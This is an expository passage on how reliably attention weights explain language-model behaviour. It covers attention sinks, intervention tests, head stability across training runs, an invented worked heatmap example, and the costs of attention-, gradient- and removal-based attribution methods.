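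A convincing correlation between attention and errors can still fail when tested by an intervention. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked whether the user believed X. The right answer was always yes, even if X was false. Nine of the models gave false claims significantly more attention when they answered wrongly.

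Nguyen and Salim then lowered the attention scores from the answer to the claim in every layer. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 73.9% to 82.4%, but Qwen 3.5 9B improved only from 63.2% to 64.1%. The other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. The researchers did not change attention within the prompt, so information about the claim could still have reached the answer through other tokens.

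A small effect from disabling a component doesn't prove that the component did nothing, either. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ranked the heads of a prompt-injection detector by how much they pushed its decision and how much they added to the residual stream. Disabling the six heads ranked highest for detected attacks lowered the F1 score by only 0.014. The researchers suspect that other heads compensated.

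Repeating the test with paraphrases is enough for a claim about one model, but a claim about what training generally produces requires testing several models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting points and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity between matched heads' attention maps was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

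Sinks can inflate even these figures. If two heads each put 0.9 on the first token but the remaining 0.1 on different words, the cosine between their weights is still 0.99. A comparison should therefore also include the similarity without the sink.

A head's number doesn't reliably indicate what the head does across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads developed at similar times in different copies of a model but often in different places. Rankings of words can also change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports preliminary results in which 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had an unstable order across fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

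### The checks applied to one heatmap

In an invented example, a classifier assigns "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the review "The cast is great but the plot is dull." Averaged over all heads, the classification token puts 0.45 of its attention on the separator and no more than 0.06 on any word. The reader therefore examines one head that affected predictions on other reviews. The last two columns show the probability of "negative" after replacing a word with a neutral one, and after blocking only this head's attention to a token.

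| Token | Weight | Weight with filler text | Contribution | Word replaced | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.60 | 0.74 | 3% | – | 0.97 |
| "but" | 0.18 | 0.16 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| "dull" | 0.12 | 0.02 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| "great" | 0.04 | 0.02 | −4% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| All others | 0.06 | 0.06 | 23% | – | – |

The separator has a sink score of 0.58, so most tokens, not just the classification token, attend to it. In the filler text ("The cast is here and the plot is there."), "and" gets nearly as much weight as "but" did, which suggests that the head attends to that position or to any conjunction. The weight on "dull" does depend on the word, and "dull" also supplies most of the head's output.

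Replacing "but" with "and" lowers the probability to 0.62, so the prediction depends on "but" even though the weight on it is mostly positional. Blocking this head's attention to "but" has almost no effect, so the word must influence the prediction mainly through other routes. For "dull", blocking lowers the probability to 0.82 and replacement lowers it to 0.15, so this head carries only part of the word's influence. As a control, replacing "cast" with "crew" leaves the probability at 0.89.

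Blocking attention to the separator raises the probability of a negative review from 0.90 to 0.97 because the remaining weights grow by a factor of 2.5, which takes the weight on "dull" from 0.12 to 0.30. Setting the separator's value vector to zero without changing the weights leaves the probability at 0.90, so the increase doesn't come from removing evidence for a positive review.

The reader then tries 20 paraphrases, and "dull" or its synonym makes the largest contribution in 17 of them. Four of five retrained models have a similar head, each in a different place. These results support the claims that the model relied on "dull" for this prediction and that this head carried some of the effect, but not the claim that "dull" accounted for 12% of the decision.

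### Why deleting sinks can discard information

Filtering out attention sinks hides how much attention they received. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.5 and two words 0.3 and 0.2 for one answer, then 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 for another. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives the words 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases. If the sink's weight differs between right and wrong answers, filtering removes information that could help distinguish them.

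SinkProbe, the method presented in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, uses sink scores to predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported by the input. It calculates the score of every token in every head, sorts the scores and keeps the highest few, without recording which tokens they came from. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples then makes the prediction from those scores.

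The researchers tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. It did better than six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Most of its leads were small, often around 1%, but several of the competing methods also depend partly on sinks. One of them uses a token's sink score minus the weight the token gives itself.

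The highest sink score almost always belonged to a token in the prompt, usually the beginning-of-sequence marker. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer, and including a few of them markedly improved detection. Filtering out only the marker would keep some of this information, but filtering out all special tokens and punctuation could lose much more.

The researchers describe the link between strong sinks and hallucinations as correlational, so SinkProbe doesn't show that weakening sinks would make answers more accurate. It does show that a weight can help predict an error even if it gives little indication of which words the model used. Mutisya and Mugane's advice to report raw and filtered figures side by side is therefore sensible.

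Deleting a sink from a plot leaves the model unchanged, but suppressing it in the model can reduce accuracy. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports this loss in two models that process sound and video. The effect depends on the type of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that masking the main sinks does little harm to models that generate text by repeatedly filling in masked words.

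### Correcting weights before using them

Some systems use attention weights in their computations, so an artifact in the weights can directly affect their results. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AttentionPO, a method that trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), gives every token in a response the same importance. AttentionPO asks the model which response is better and gives more importance to the tokens that the model attends to when judging.

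The method makes two corrections. It asks for the verdict twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averages the weights to reduce the effect of position. It then deals with the sink on each response's first token. In one model this token held 8.25% of the weight in responses averaging about 360 tokens, roughly 30 times an equal share. For a response of $n$ tokens, AttentionPO sets the first weight to $1/n$ and rescales the others:

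$$a_t \leftarrow a_t\,\frac{1-1/n}{\sum_{q=2}^{n} a_q} \qquad (t \ge 2)$$

Unlike the NLLB-200 filter, this keeps the first token in training at average importance.

On AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 60.77%, compared with 49.02% for DPO. Restoring the sink slightly lowered the other three reported scores but raised this one to 61.14%, contrary to the paper's statement that the model did worse on every benchmark with the sink restored. Most of the gain over DPO therefore didn't depend on correcting the sink.

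The corrected weights may contain another artifact. The tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". A model that is about to give a verdict may attend to words that resemble verdicts, whether or not they make a response good. Better training results show that the weights were useful, but they don't show that the weights explain the model's judgment.

Search systems make a larger correction. The method in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* subtracts the attention scores it gets with "N/A" as the question, then discards tokens whose corrected scores are unusually negative. Without calibration, its average score fell from 57.1 to 50.0 on two single-step search tasks and from 64.3 to 58.2 on two that required combining documents. Using only the question's last token instead of all its tokens lowered the averages more,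 to 46.3 and 47.2. *ReAttn* (2026) builds on the same subtraction.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient for each attention head. Their method, AT2, scores a passage by multiplying each head's attention to it by that head's coefficient and adding up the results. To find the coefficients, they blocked random parts of 2,000 training examples and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. AT2 predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run many removals for every new response. It worked well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging the heads did poorly. But each coefficient applies to a whole head, so AT2 can't discount a sink inside a useful head without also discounting that head's attention to other tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image.

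### What each method costs and can support

Attention weights, gradients and removal tests answer different questions, so the cheapest method isn't always a substitute for the others.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The model's internals | Little beyond an ordinary run | Where a head drew its information |
| Gradients | The model's internals | A backward pass | How the output responds to a very small change |
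| Token removal | Inputs and outputs | One run per removal | Whether the output changes without the token |
| Blocked attention | The model's internals | One run per change | Whether the output depends on that route |

For Llama-3.1-8B, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found AT2 more than twice as fast as one ordinary run and eight times as fast as one backward pass. AT2's time includes recalculating the attention weights, which many fast attention programs don't store. Removal methods needed at least 32 runs per response to do as well. Training AT2 took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs, so it saves computation over removal methods only after explaining about 2,000 responses.

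Gradient methods can be faster than attention methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of image models, gradient methods took 21 to 40 milliseconds per image and attention methods took 41 to 57. Covering parts of the image one at a time took 11 seconds. The researchers found little practical benefit from the slower methods, but they based this on how well the explanations located objects. An explanation can point to the right object even if the model used the background.

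Removal can be used on the most models because, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it doesn't require gradients. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can still delete a sentence and compare the answers. But the result depends on what replaces the deleted text, as *ICE* (2026) finds in several languages. The same study shows that neither attention nor gradients is reliably better. For one model in French, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness and attention 59.6%, while for another model in German, attention scored 82.7% and gradients 80.4%.

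Combining the methods reduces the number of model runs. Removing each of 1,000 tokens separately takes 1,000 runs, and testing every pair would take almost 500,000. A reader can instead use attention or gradients to choose 20 candidates, then remove those and 20 random tokens one at a time, which takes 40 runs. If the random tokens matter as much as the candidates, the ranking has failed and the reader needs to search more widely.
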